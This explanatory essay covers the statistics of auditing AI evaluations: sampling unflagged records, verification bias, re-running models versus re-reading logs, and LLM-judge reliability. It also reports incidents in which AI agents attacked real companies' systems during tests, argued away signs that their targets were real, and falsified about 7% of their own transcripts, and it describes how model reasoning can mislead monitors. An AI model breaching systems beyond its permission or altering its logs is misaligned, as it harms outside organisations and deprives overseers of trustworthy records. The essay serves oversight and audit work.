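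When reviewers can't avoid recognising the source, some questions can still be answered without their judgment. After their blinding failed, Vollmer and colleagues relied first on the stored retrieval logs, which a program could use to check whether an answer's citations matched the passages the model had received. Logs can likewise show whether an agent deleted a file, regardless of who made the agent.

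## What error rate can an audit establish?

Even if the blinding works perfectly and the reviewers never make a mistake, the audit can report the wrong error rate if the organisers give them the wrong records.

Take an archive of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The original grader had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flagged 80% of the harmful outputs, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it cleared 95% of the harmless ones:

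| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The grader made 65 mistakes, so its true error rate is 6.5%. Suppose the auditors re-review only the 125 flagged outputs, because people complain about those and there are few enough to read. The auditors find all 45 false alarms but none of the 20 misses, and they report an error rate of 4.5%.

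Correcting the labels only slightly improves the estimated share of harmful outputs, which changes from 12.5% to 8% when the true share is 10%. The grader also appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, because it flagged every harmful output that the auditors know about. Adding reviewers wouldn't help, because none of them would see the 20 harmful outputs that the grader missed.

The problem is worse when comparing graders. Suppose a laxer grader flags 50 of the harmful outputs and 5 of the harmless ones. The same kind of audit would report an error rate of 0.5%, a ninth of the first grader's, even though the laxer grader misses 50 harmful outputs and the first misses only 20. For a grader that flagged nothing, the audit would report an error rate of zero.

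Reviewing only disputed records has a similar defect. If the first grader misses 20 harmful outputs and a second grader misses 15 of the same ones, the two disagree about only five, and experts who review only the disputes will never see the other 15.

### Sampling the records nobody flagged

The remedy is to add a random sample of the unflagged records to the audit. The auditors could read 100 of the 875, shuffled among the flagged ones so that they can't tell which group a record came from. They should expect to find two or three misses, meaning records that ought to have been flagged.

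They can't simply pool the results. They have now read 225 records and found 47 errors, which is 21%, but flagged records are heavily overrepresented among the 225. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, corrects for this by weighting each record by the inverse of its probability of selection:

estimated errors = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed records

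Here yᵢ is 1 if the label on record i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditors select that record. A wrong label on record i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then counts as 1/πᵢ, so on average it counts as one error.

| | Records | Reviewed | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 125 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 875 | 100 | 8.75 | 2 | 17.5 |
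| Total | 1,000 | 225 | | 47 | 62.5 |

The estimated error rate is 6.25%, close to the true 6.5%. But it rests on two records. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.04%, so the 875 unflagged records could plausibly contain anywhere from about 2 to 62 misses. That puts the total error rate between 4.7% and 10.7%, and the grader's sensitivity between 56% and 98%. (The interval ignores the fact that the auditors read more than a tenth of the group, which would narrow it slightly.)

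About one time in twelve, the sample would contain no misses, and the estimate would fall back to 4.5%. The auditors should still publish an interval in that case, whose upper limit would be about 32 misses.

Reading 400 unflagged records instead of 100 would narrow the range considerably. If the auditors found nine misses among the 400, the range for all 875 would be roughly 9 to 37. Auditors can also improve the estimate without reading more records, by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose a second judge model marks 75 of the 875 as doubtful, and 16 of the 20 misses are among them. With a budget of 100 records, the auditors might read all 75 doubtful ones and 25 of the other 800. Usually the 25 contain no miss and the estimate is 16. About one time in eight they contain one, which counts as 32 because each of the 25 represents 32 records, and the estimate jumps to 48.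 The method is right on average, but any single audit gives an estimate that is either too low or far too high. Reading 50 from each group gives a typical error of about 8 misses, compared with 11 for the 75/25 split and 12 for the simple random sample.

Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call 2% of harmless records harmful, they will report about two imaginary misses among the 98 harmless records in the sample of 100. The estimate would then double from 17.5 to 35. Sending only the apparent misses to an adjudicator would remove the imaginary ones but not recover any that the reviewers overlooked.

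### How medicine learned this

In the 1990s, laboratories had to evaluate new DNA tests for chlamydia against cell culture, which misses some infections. When the new test was positive and the culture negative, either one could be wrong. Many laboratories used "discrepant analysis", which Green, Black and Johnson describe in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998). The laboratory runs a further test on those specimens, reclassifies a patient as infected if that test is also positive, and recalculates the new test's accuracy.

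Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that this method makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high, even if the further test is perfect. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 specimens are infected. Culture detects 80 of them and gives no false alarms. The new test detects 72 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 that culture missed, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

Measured against culture alone, the test's sensitivity appears to be 72/80, or 90%. The perfect further test then confirms the 8 extra infections, and the figure becomes 80/88, or 91%. Each confirmed infection adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, which can only raise it. The 12 infections that both tests missed are still counted as healthy patients, because the laboratory never retests them.

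Four years later, Hadgu (2000) was still arguing against the practice in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, convened several of its advisory panels in 1998 to discuss how to resolve discrepant results, and its statistical guidance for test makers specifically discusses the practice and its problems. An AI team makes the same mistake when it compares a new judge model with an old grader and asks experts to review only the outputs that the new judge flagged and the old grader didn't.

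In medicine, the bias from checking only the flagged records is called partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

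This correction, which Begg and Greenes introduced, uses the same inverse weighting as the audit above and is just as unstable. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%; with one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. Better screening tests leave fewer misses to find, which makes their accuracy harder to estimate.

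The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. In a clinic, a patient with a normal scan but worrying symptoms is more likely to have a biopsy, so the 40 may be sicker than the other 360. Auditors, unlike doctors, can make the assumption true by selecting unflagged records at random. The assumption fails if they pick records that look interesting.

An audit also has to check flagged and unflagged records in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of later signs of a blood clot. An audit has the same weakness if people read the flagged records and a judge model reads the rest, because any misses the judge model shares with the original grader will stay hidden.

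### A floor for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a large selective review. Its 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had struggled with, or 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

The finding corresponds to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so if those 82 flaws are real, the error rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4%. If all 362 unaudited problems were flawed too, the rate would be 89%. The audit alone can't rule that out, though nobody believes the rate is that high.

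Of the 82 tasks, 49 had tests that were too narrow and required details that the task never mentioned. One task was to make a program use Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Another 26 tasks had tests that were too broad. One was based on a fix for three bugs, and its tests covered all three, although the task described only one. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

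If any of the engineers reviewing a problem flagged an issue, another team verified it. OpenAI describes no such check for problems that nobody flagged. This check removes false alarms but recovers no misses, which fits the words "at least". It also relies heavily on the second team. If each of six engineers, the minimum per problem, independently had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound problem, about 47% of sound problems would reach that team. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team could see the engineers' objections before forming its own view.

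The problems that o3 solved consistently probably have fewer flaws, because an unfair test usually makes a model fail. But models sometimes pass unfair tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on its memory of the software's later release notes. Tests that are too lenient would also be hard to find by auditing only the problems that o3 did not solve consistently, since lenient tests let models pass.

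A modest random sample would settle much of this. Suppose engineers reviewed 60 of the remaining 362 problems and found three flawed. Each would represent about six flawed problems, so the benchmark estimate would be 82 + 18 = 100 problems, or 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 26%.

Even without such a sample, the lower bound is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier been confident that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, partly because the benchmark contains only issues whose fixes the projects' maintainers had merged. Ten percent would be 50 problems, but OpenAI found 82 flawed ones after examining little more than a quarter of the set. Unless OpenAI's definition of a flaw is much broader than Epoch's, the earlier estimate was too low.

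### Patches that had already passed

OpenAI examined problems that models had failed, whereas METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined patches that had passed the same benchmark. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results don't describe current systems. They covered 95 of the 500 problems, from three projects. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

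The study was only partly blind:

| Information | What METR did |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or a model wrote the patch, and which model | Withheld it |
| That people had written some of the patches | Told the maintainers |
| That the projects had already merged those patches | Withheld it |
| That the patches had passed an automated grader | Told the maintainers |

The maintainers may have been able to guess who wrote a patch, and METR does not claim otherwise. The human patches were in the projects' own history, and code written by models has recognisable patterns.

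After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human patches, the share of patches they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without this adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers were told that the patches had passed, which should have made them more lenient if it had any effect, so a fully blind review would probably not have narrowed the gap.

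The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so METR's data can't show whether the larger gap there comes from the project or the reviewer.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. It supports this with a check of 31 failed patches on 27 problems, in which the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem (3.7%). These patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random sample, so they can't be weighted to represent all failed patches. Even in a random sample, 1 out of 27 would be compatible with a rate as high as 19%. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's roughly 30 failed patches, about one would have been acceptable at a rate of 3.7%, and about six at 19%. Six patches out of 95 problems would close only a small part of a 35-point gap, so METR's main result seems to hold.

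METR's 3.7% is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, because the two audits measured different things. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct patch, and it picked problems that a strong model had struggled with. METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which may have failed the tests for good reasons as well as bad ones. Because maintainers accept only 68% of merged human patches, they will also reject some of the valid patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

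The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and others for poor style, which the tests were not meant to check. All of these rejections count as errors in the "pass" label if "pass" is taken to mean that an agent's code is ready to merge, but the style rejections don't count if it is taken to mean only that the code works.

### A blind follow-up with a very different result

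In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues gave models the machine-learning papers published up to a certain date and asked them to predict the ideas that would appear next. A judge model then compared each prediction with later papers and decided whether any of them matched. Li and colleagues twice had people check the verdicts of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, in an early version of the experiment:

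| | Earlier study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | One expert | Eight members of the research group |
| Judge's verdict and reasons | Hidden, then shown where the expert disagreed | Hidden |
| Pairs of prediction and paper | 80 | 340 |
| Share of the judge's matches that people confirmed (precision) | 0.90 | 0.456 |
| Share of people's matches that the judge found (recall) | Not estimated | 0.043 |
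| Agreement between annotators | Impossible to measure | Kappa of 0.135 |

The fall in precision from 0.90 to 0.456 is too large to be due to chance. The 0.90 comes from 36 of 40 pairs and has a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.97.

Some of the fall probably comes from hiding the judge's reasons. In the earlier study, the expert labelled the pairs blind, then reconsidered only the disagreements with the judge after reading its explanation. Any change could therefore only move a label towards the judge's. This is discrepant analysis again, with the judge's own argument in place of an independent test. Li and colleagues no longer cite the 0.90 as the judge's precision, but they report only the reconciled labels. Without the expert's original blind labels, readers can't tell how much the reconciliation added.

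The follow-up differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to blinding. It used eight people instead of one, different pairs, and brief instructions, whereas the judge had a detailed scale with examples. The same two numbers could result if the expert was lenient and the group was confused.

The recall of 0.043 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.067) is very low, but weighting the earlier study's sample to reflect its full pool gives a similar result. The judge had found matches in only about 1.7% of the 51,770 pairs in that pool, or roughly 880. In the sample, the expert confirmed 36 of 40 matches and also found 6 matches among 40 pairs that the judge had rejected. Counting the sampled pairs directly gives a recall of 36/42, or 86%, but the 40 rejected pairs represent nearly 51,000. The expert called 12% of the borderline rejections and 20% of the clear ones matches. At those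 rates, the full pool would contain between about 6,100 and 10,200 missed matches and some 790 correctly identified ones, for a recall of 7% to 11%. The labels behind this estimate had already shifted towards the judge's.

The thousands of apparent misses may not be real, because slightly generous annotators can produce this result by themselves when real matches are rare. Suppose the judge were perfect, and annotators confirmed all 880 of its matches but also called 15% of the remaining pairs matches. They would report about 7,600 misses, and the judge's recall would appear to be about 10%. Such generosity is quite possible, since the kappa of 0.135 is little better than chance. The kappa is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 pairs that more than one person labelled.

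So the follow-up is good evidence against the 0.90 figure but weak evidence for any particular replacement. Li and colleagues largely agree, and they don't use either study to correct their current scores, which come from a later version of the experiment.

### When reviewers disagree legitimately

Auditors who report an error rate assume that each record has a correct label. For some records, competent people who have read everything will still disagree about the label, so the rate depends on how the auditors count those records.

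Suppose that 70% of qualified reviewers would call a certain output harmful. "Harmful" is the best label for it, but a randomly chosen reviewer will disagree 30% of the time. If an archive has 100 such outputs and 900 clear ones, a grader that always gives the majority's verdict will appear to have an error rate of about 3%. An audit with one reviewer per record can't distinguish this grader from one that is wrong on 30 clear cases.

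A useful check is to compare how often reviewers disagree with the grader and with each other. Two randomly chosen reviewers would disagree about each contested output with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If reviewers dispute the grader's labels less often than they dispute each other's, the grader is at least as close to the general opinion as a typical reviewer. The comparison requires at least two blind verdicts on each record in a random sample.

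With more verdicts per record, auditors can show how the error rate depends on the number of reviewers who must reject a label for it to count as wrong. Suppose that five people review each of 200 records. All five reject the old label on 6 records, exactly four reject it on 8, and exactly three on 10. The error rate is 3% if only unanimous rejections count, 7% if four are enough, and 12% by simple majority. Publishing all three rates is more useful than choosing one, because the first is a fair estimate of plain mistakes and the differences between them show how many other labels are contested.

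METR dealt with disagreement by dividing the merge rate for a model's patches by the merge rate for human patches. If maintainers would merge 34% of the model's patches and 68% of the human ones, METR reports the model's score as 50%. This is exactly right if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If they also accept 10% of the undeserving ones, the share of the model's patches that deserve merging is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the model's adjusted score could be anything from 43% to 63%. METR says that its published intervals leave this uncertainty out.

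The reasons for the missing 32% are also unclear. The maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, which suggests that they mostly objected to small details. The lack of test tools may also have contributed, and a project's standards can change over the years. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them, so METR can't compare their verdicts on the same patch.

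An audit should record a case as contested only when reviewers accept the same facts and the same rule but still reach different verdicts. If one reviewer noticed a deleted file and the other didn't, one of them made a mistake. If they read a vague instruction differently, as Li and colleagues' annotators may have done, the organisers should fix the instruction and ask again.

Auditors can sort these cases by asking reviewers for their reasons. METR had its maintainers choose a main reason for each rejection, so a reader who cares only whether the code works can ignore rejections over style and count the patches that failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

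## What can re-running the model show that re-reading its records cannot?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an internal research model had broken into a real company's systems during a security test, realised that the company was real, and stopped. In September, Anthropic reported that it had re-run the same model from that point in the transcript, allowing it up to ten further actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

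These findings don't conflict. A record shows what a system did once, under conditions that may never return. Re-running the system gives an estimate of how often it does something under the re-run conditions. Only the record could show that the model stopped on that occasion, and re-runs were needed to show that it usually wouldn't have.

Anthropic had found the stop somewhat encouraging because it came from the newest of the three models in its July report, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. In re-runs, the harmful actions proved more typical than the stop. When Anthropic re-ran each model for one turn from just before a harmful step, Claude Mythos 5 took the step about 77% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 about 83%, and the internal model nearly always. When auditors pick a moment because something surprising happened there, re-runs will usually look more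 ordinary.

The 5.5% figure doesn't settle whether the model would eventually have stopped. If every further ten actions had the same independent chance of a stop, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if a model that fails to stop once tends to go on failing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Starting over or starting in the middle

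A full re-run restarts the system on the original task. A partial re-run, which Anthropic calls resampling, keeps the stored transcript up to a chosen point and has the model continue from there. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 50 full re-runs of one would take 500 to 1,700 hours. A partial re-run is much shorter and starts at the moment in question.

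The drawback of a partial re-run is that the model starts with everything already in the transcript, including its own earlier misconduct. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits shortly before points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A re-run from late in a bad transcript therefore can't show how often the model would get into that position.

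Partial re-runs can test causes, which a reader of the transcript can only guess at. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target in its task. It may have done so because it didn't take the company's reality seriously, or because it thought it had permission. Anthropic edited the transcript to test both explanations:

| Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which the model accessed the real site | Re-runs in which it did more than read |
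|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did.

Asking a model to explain its actions also re-runs it. Anthropic cut transcripts off partway, added a question and had the model answer. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the answer as private. These answers are new outputs that depend on the wording of the question, so an auditor shouldn't treat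 them as a first-hand account of the original run.

### What changes between a run and a re-run

Re-running the model can produce a different result by chance alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

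Re-running a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

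The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 texts said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were the same. The rewritten version took 42 seconds to run a test that had taken 26.

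Removing this variation helps an auditor reproduce a record, but it doesn't help estimate a rate, because a thousand identical outputs carry no more information than one. The model may still produce different text on a different chip or with different software.

Re-running the model can show that it has changed while its name stayed the same. For example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

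Versions of a model from different stages of training can differ just as much. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which involved an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6, so re-running the released Opus 4.6 would test a different model. When Anthropic later scored Claude Opus 5 for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, the average fell from about 4.4 early in the final phase of training to 1.7 late in it.

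Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can usually only re-read its records, unless they can obtain the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The developer may still be able to run it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and its 2026 tests went back to the Claude 4 models of the previous year. An independent auditor can use preserved weights only if the developer grants access. In July, Anthropic said that its discussions with METR about a review covered access to the relevant models as well as the transcripts.

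Prompts and tools change too, often because of the incident. The original prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends telling the model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. Small additions can have large effects. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every re-run. An auditor who repeats the old task with the new prompt learns whether the new prompt works, but not how often the old one failed.

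Nobody can responsibly let a model attack real companies again to see how often it does so. Anthropic instead built simulated versions, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all of these runs, the model had said it believed its surroundings were at least partly fake. That belief was true in the simulation but false in the original incident, so the simulation can't show how often a model would mistake the real internet for a fake one. The few records from the real internet remain the best evidence on that question.

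### How many re-runs are enough

If a behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it doesn't appear in n runs is:

chance of no cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour in 2% of runs, an auditor who re-runs it 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing that behaviour.

| Chance per run | Chance of no cases in 50 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
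|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives the highest plausible rate when no re-run produces a case. For n runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 50 runs, it is 5.8%.

Zeros in published results should be treated the same way. The percentages in the table on Opus 4.7 all fit 48 re-runs per condition. If that was the number, the 0% after the message prohibiting access is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a model deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The interval for that figure was roughly 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model had as many runs, the true rate for any of them could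 still be 5%.

Failing to reproduce a behaviour can't refute an authentic log of it. If the behaviour doesn't appear in a thousand re-runs, the auditor learns that it is rare or that the conditions have changed.

Re-runs do have some bearing when the authenticity of the record is in doubt. Suppose a user sends in a screenshot of an alarming answer, nobody kept the log, and the developer considers it 90% likely to be genuine. If it is genuine, assume that the model gives such an answer in 2% of runs. After 50 clean re-runs, the probability that the screenshot is genuine is:

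(0.9 × 0.364) / (0.9 × 0.364 + 0.1 × 1) = 77%

After 150 clean re-runs it would be about 30%. This calculation assumes the model, prompt and settings are the same, which a developer with only a screenshot can rarely confirm.

The assumption that runs are independent is often the weakest one. If an auditor runs ten tasks 50 times each, and runs of the same task tend to have similar results, the 500 runs provide less information than 500 independent runs would. With n runs in total, m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the effective sample size is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For a correlation of 0.2, that is 500/10.8, or about 46. Adding tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones.

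Agents can also affect one another's runs directly. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's system in four separate runs and found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had created. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages. Treating such runs as independent trials would make an estimate look far more precise than it is.

An average over a whole archive can also hide a problem concentrated in one test. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor would need about 70,000 re-runs of the same mix of tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Four of the six came from a single test, so re-running that test might have revealed the problem much sooner, but the auditor would have needed the records to know which test to choose.

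### Searching old agent logs

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and identified the first three incidents the next day. It could read so many transcripts in that time because AI agents did the searching. Later searches were much larger:

| Search | Records | How the searchers examined them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 evaluation runs | AI agents searched the transcripts | Three incidents |
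| Anthropic, after August | About 481 million transcripts | A scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million that it flagged | The same three incidents and the fourth, with no others as serious |
| METR at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Three investigators, who relied heavily on AI agents | About 700 agents had joined the attack |

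Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is useful but weak evidence that it would catch others. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and its designers already knew what those four looked like. Claude read only the 2% of transcripts that the first scan had flagged, so the search could have missed an incident whose transcript showed no web or network addresses. Anthropic doesn't report checking a random sample of the other 98% for missed incidents, or say how many of the 9.2 million transcripts people read.

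METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations has found no evidence so far that agents had hacked third parties.

In the OpenAI investigation, the difficulty was instead to establish which records existed. METR reports that OpenAI invited the team back twice. The first time, the investigators clarified how OpenAI had put the data together. The second time, they received a more complete set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The team used about $400,000 in computing credits and cautions that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable.

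Before these incidents, nobody read most of this material. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. More human review might not have been enough. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms.

### Whether anyone reviewed the logs blind

Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the incidents mentions a blinded review. The people who assessed the transcripts knew they were looking at incidents, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

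In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it described the models' behaviour as misaligned and said it should not have relied on Claude's own words to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The transcripts hadn't changed, but by then the company had studied them more closely and run its experiments. A panel that didn't know Anthropic's first interpretation could have shown how much of it the transcripts alone supported.

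Two of Anthropic's experiments resemble blind re-grading, and both suggest that a model's written reasoning can mislead a reviewer. In one, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript and decided whether it came from a real system. They judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only about 1% as real. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original reasoning didn't address the question for 27% of the results. But it described 72% of them as part of a simulation, so the unaddressed results can't explain most of the gap.

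In the other experiment, Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads stored transcripts. The monitor flagged around 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when they didn't, because the claims about a simulation had led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. The effect was reversed for the internal research model, whose reasoning had identified the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing once that reasoning was removed. A staged review should therefore show the model's actions before its reasoning.

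Hindsight can also bias audits of people's decisions. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required. Two weeks later, agents in runs of the same evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. To avoid the bias that affected the anesthesiologists, OpenAI could show outside specialists only the evidence available on 27 June, mixed with alerts that were not followed by an incident, and see how many would have stopped the run.

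### What a record leaves out

A transcript can contain more than the model could see. When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, the software typically replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 incident. Before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm when Anthropic asked about it. Just afterwards, it did so in about 40% of answers. A reviewer who reads the whole log may blame the model for ignoring something it could no longer see. The archive should keep both the full log and the exact text that the model received at each step.

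A transcript can also omit details of the test environment. The internal research model lost contact with its target because the test system automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The agent could see only that the machine had stopped responding, so a reviewer would need the test's settings to know why. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents over several turns, a Claude model had to invent the responses of the tools and websites. The company acknowledges that this may have led to unrepresentative behaviour.

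The reasoning in a record is incomplete as well. Models don't write down everything that influences their actions, and companies don't always publish what the models do write. OpenAI limited METR's public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others, and readers of the report can't see the original wording of those.

Some records are false. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making the log show a different command from the one the agent had run. The true share could be higher, because some alterations may have gone undetected. Neither hashing the saved files nor re-running the agents would reveal what the agents did in the original runs. That requires evidence the agents couldn't change, such as network logs from a separate system.

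In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, returned to an earlier question about evidence from outside the transcripts. Mythos 5 had correctly noted that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then argued against that conclusion. Its own account is poor evidence of whether it believed the argument. Transcripts are often poor evidence of damage too. Anthropic says it is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether the internal research model caused any harm. The affected organisations may know more, though the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

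### Which method answers which question

| Audit question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Was the old verdict right about what the agent did? | Re-read | The full record, with the prior label hidden |
| Has any agent in a large archive done this before? | Re-grade, then re-read | People to read the flagged records and a random sample of the rest |
| Did scores change because of the judge or because of the system? | Re-grade | The same stored outputs, scored by both judges |
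| How often does the system do this now? | Re-run from the start | Enough runs for the rate in question, over many tasks |
| Was the agent's decision typical at that point? | Re-run from the middle | The original model and the exact text it had received |
| What caused the decision? | Re-run with one thing changed | An unchanged version for comparison |
| Did a fix work? | Re-run with and without the fix | The same model, tasks and tools in both conditions |
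| What did a model do that nobody can run any more? | Re-read | Records that somebody kept at the time |
| Did the agent alter its own log, or harm anyone outside the test? | None of the three is sufficient | Logs that the agent couldn't reach, and reports from those affected |
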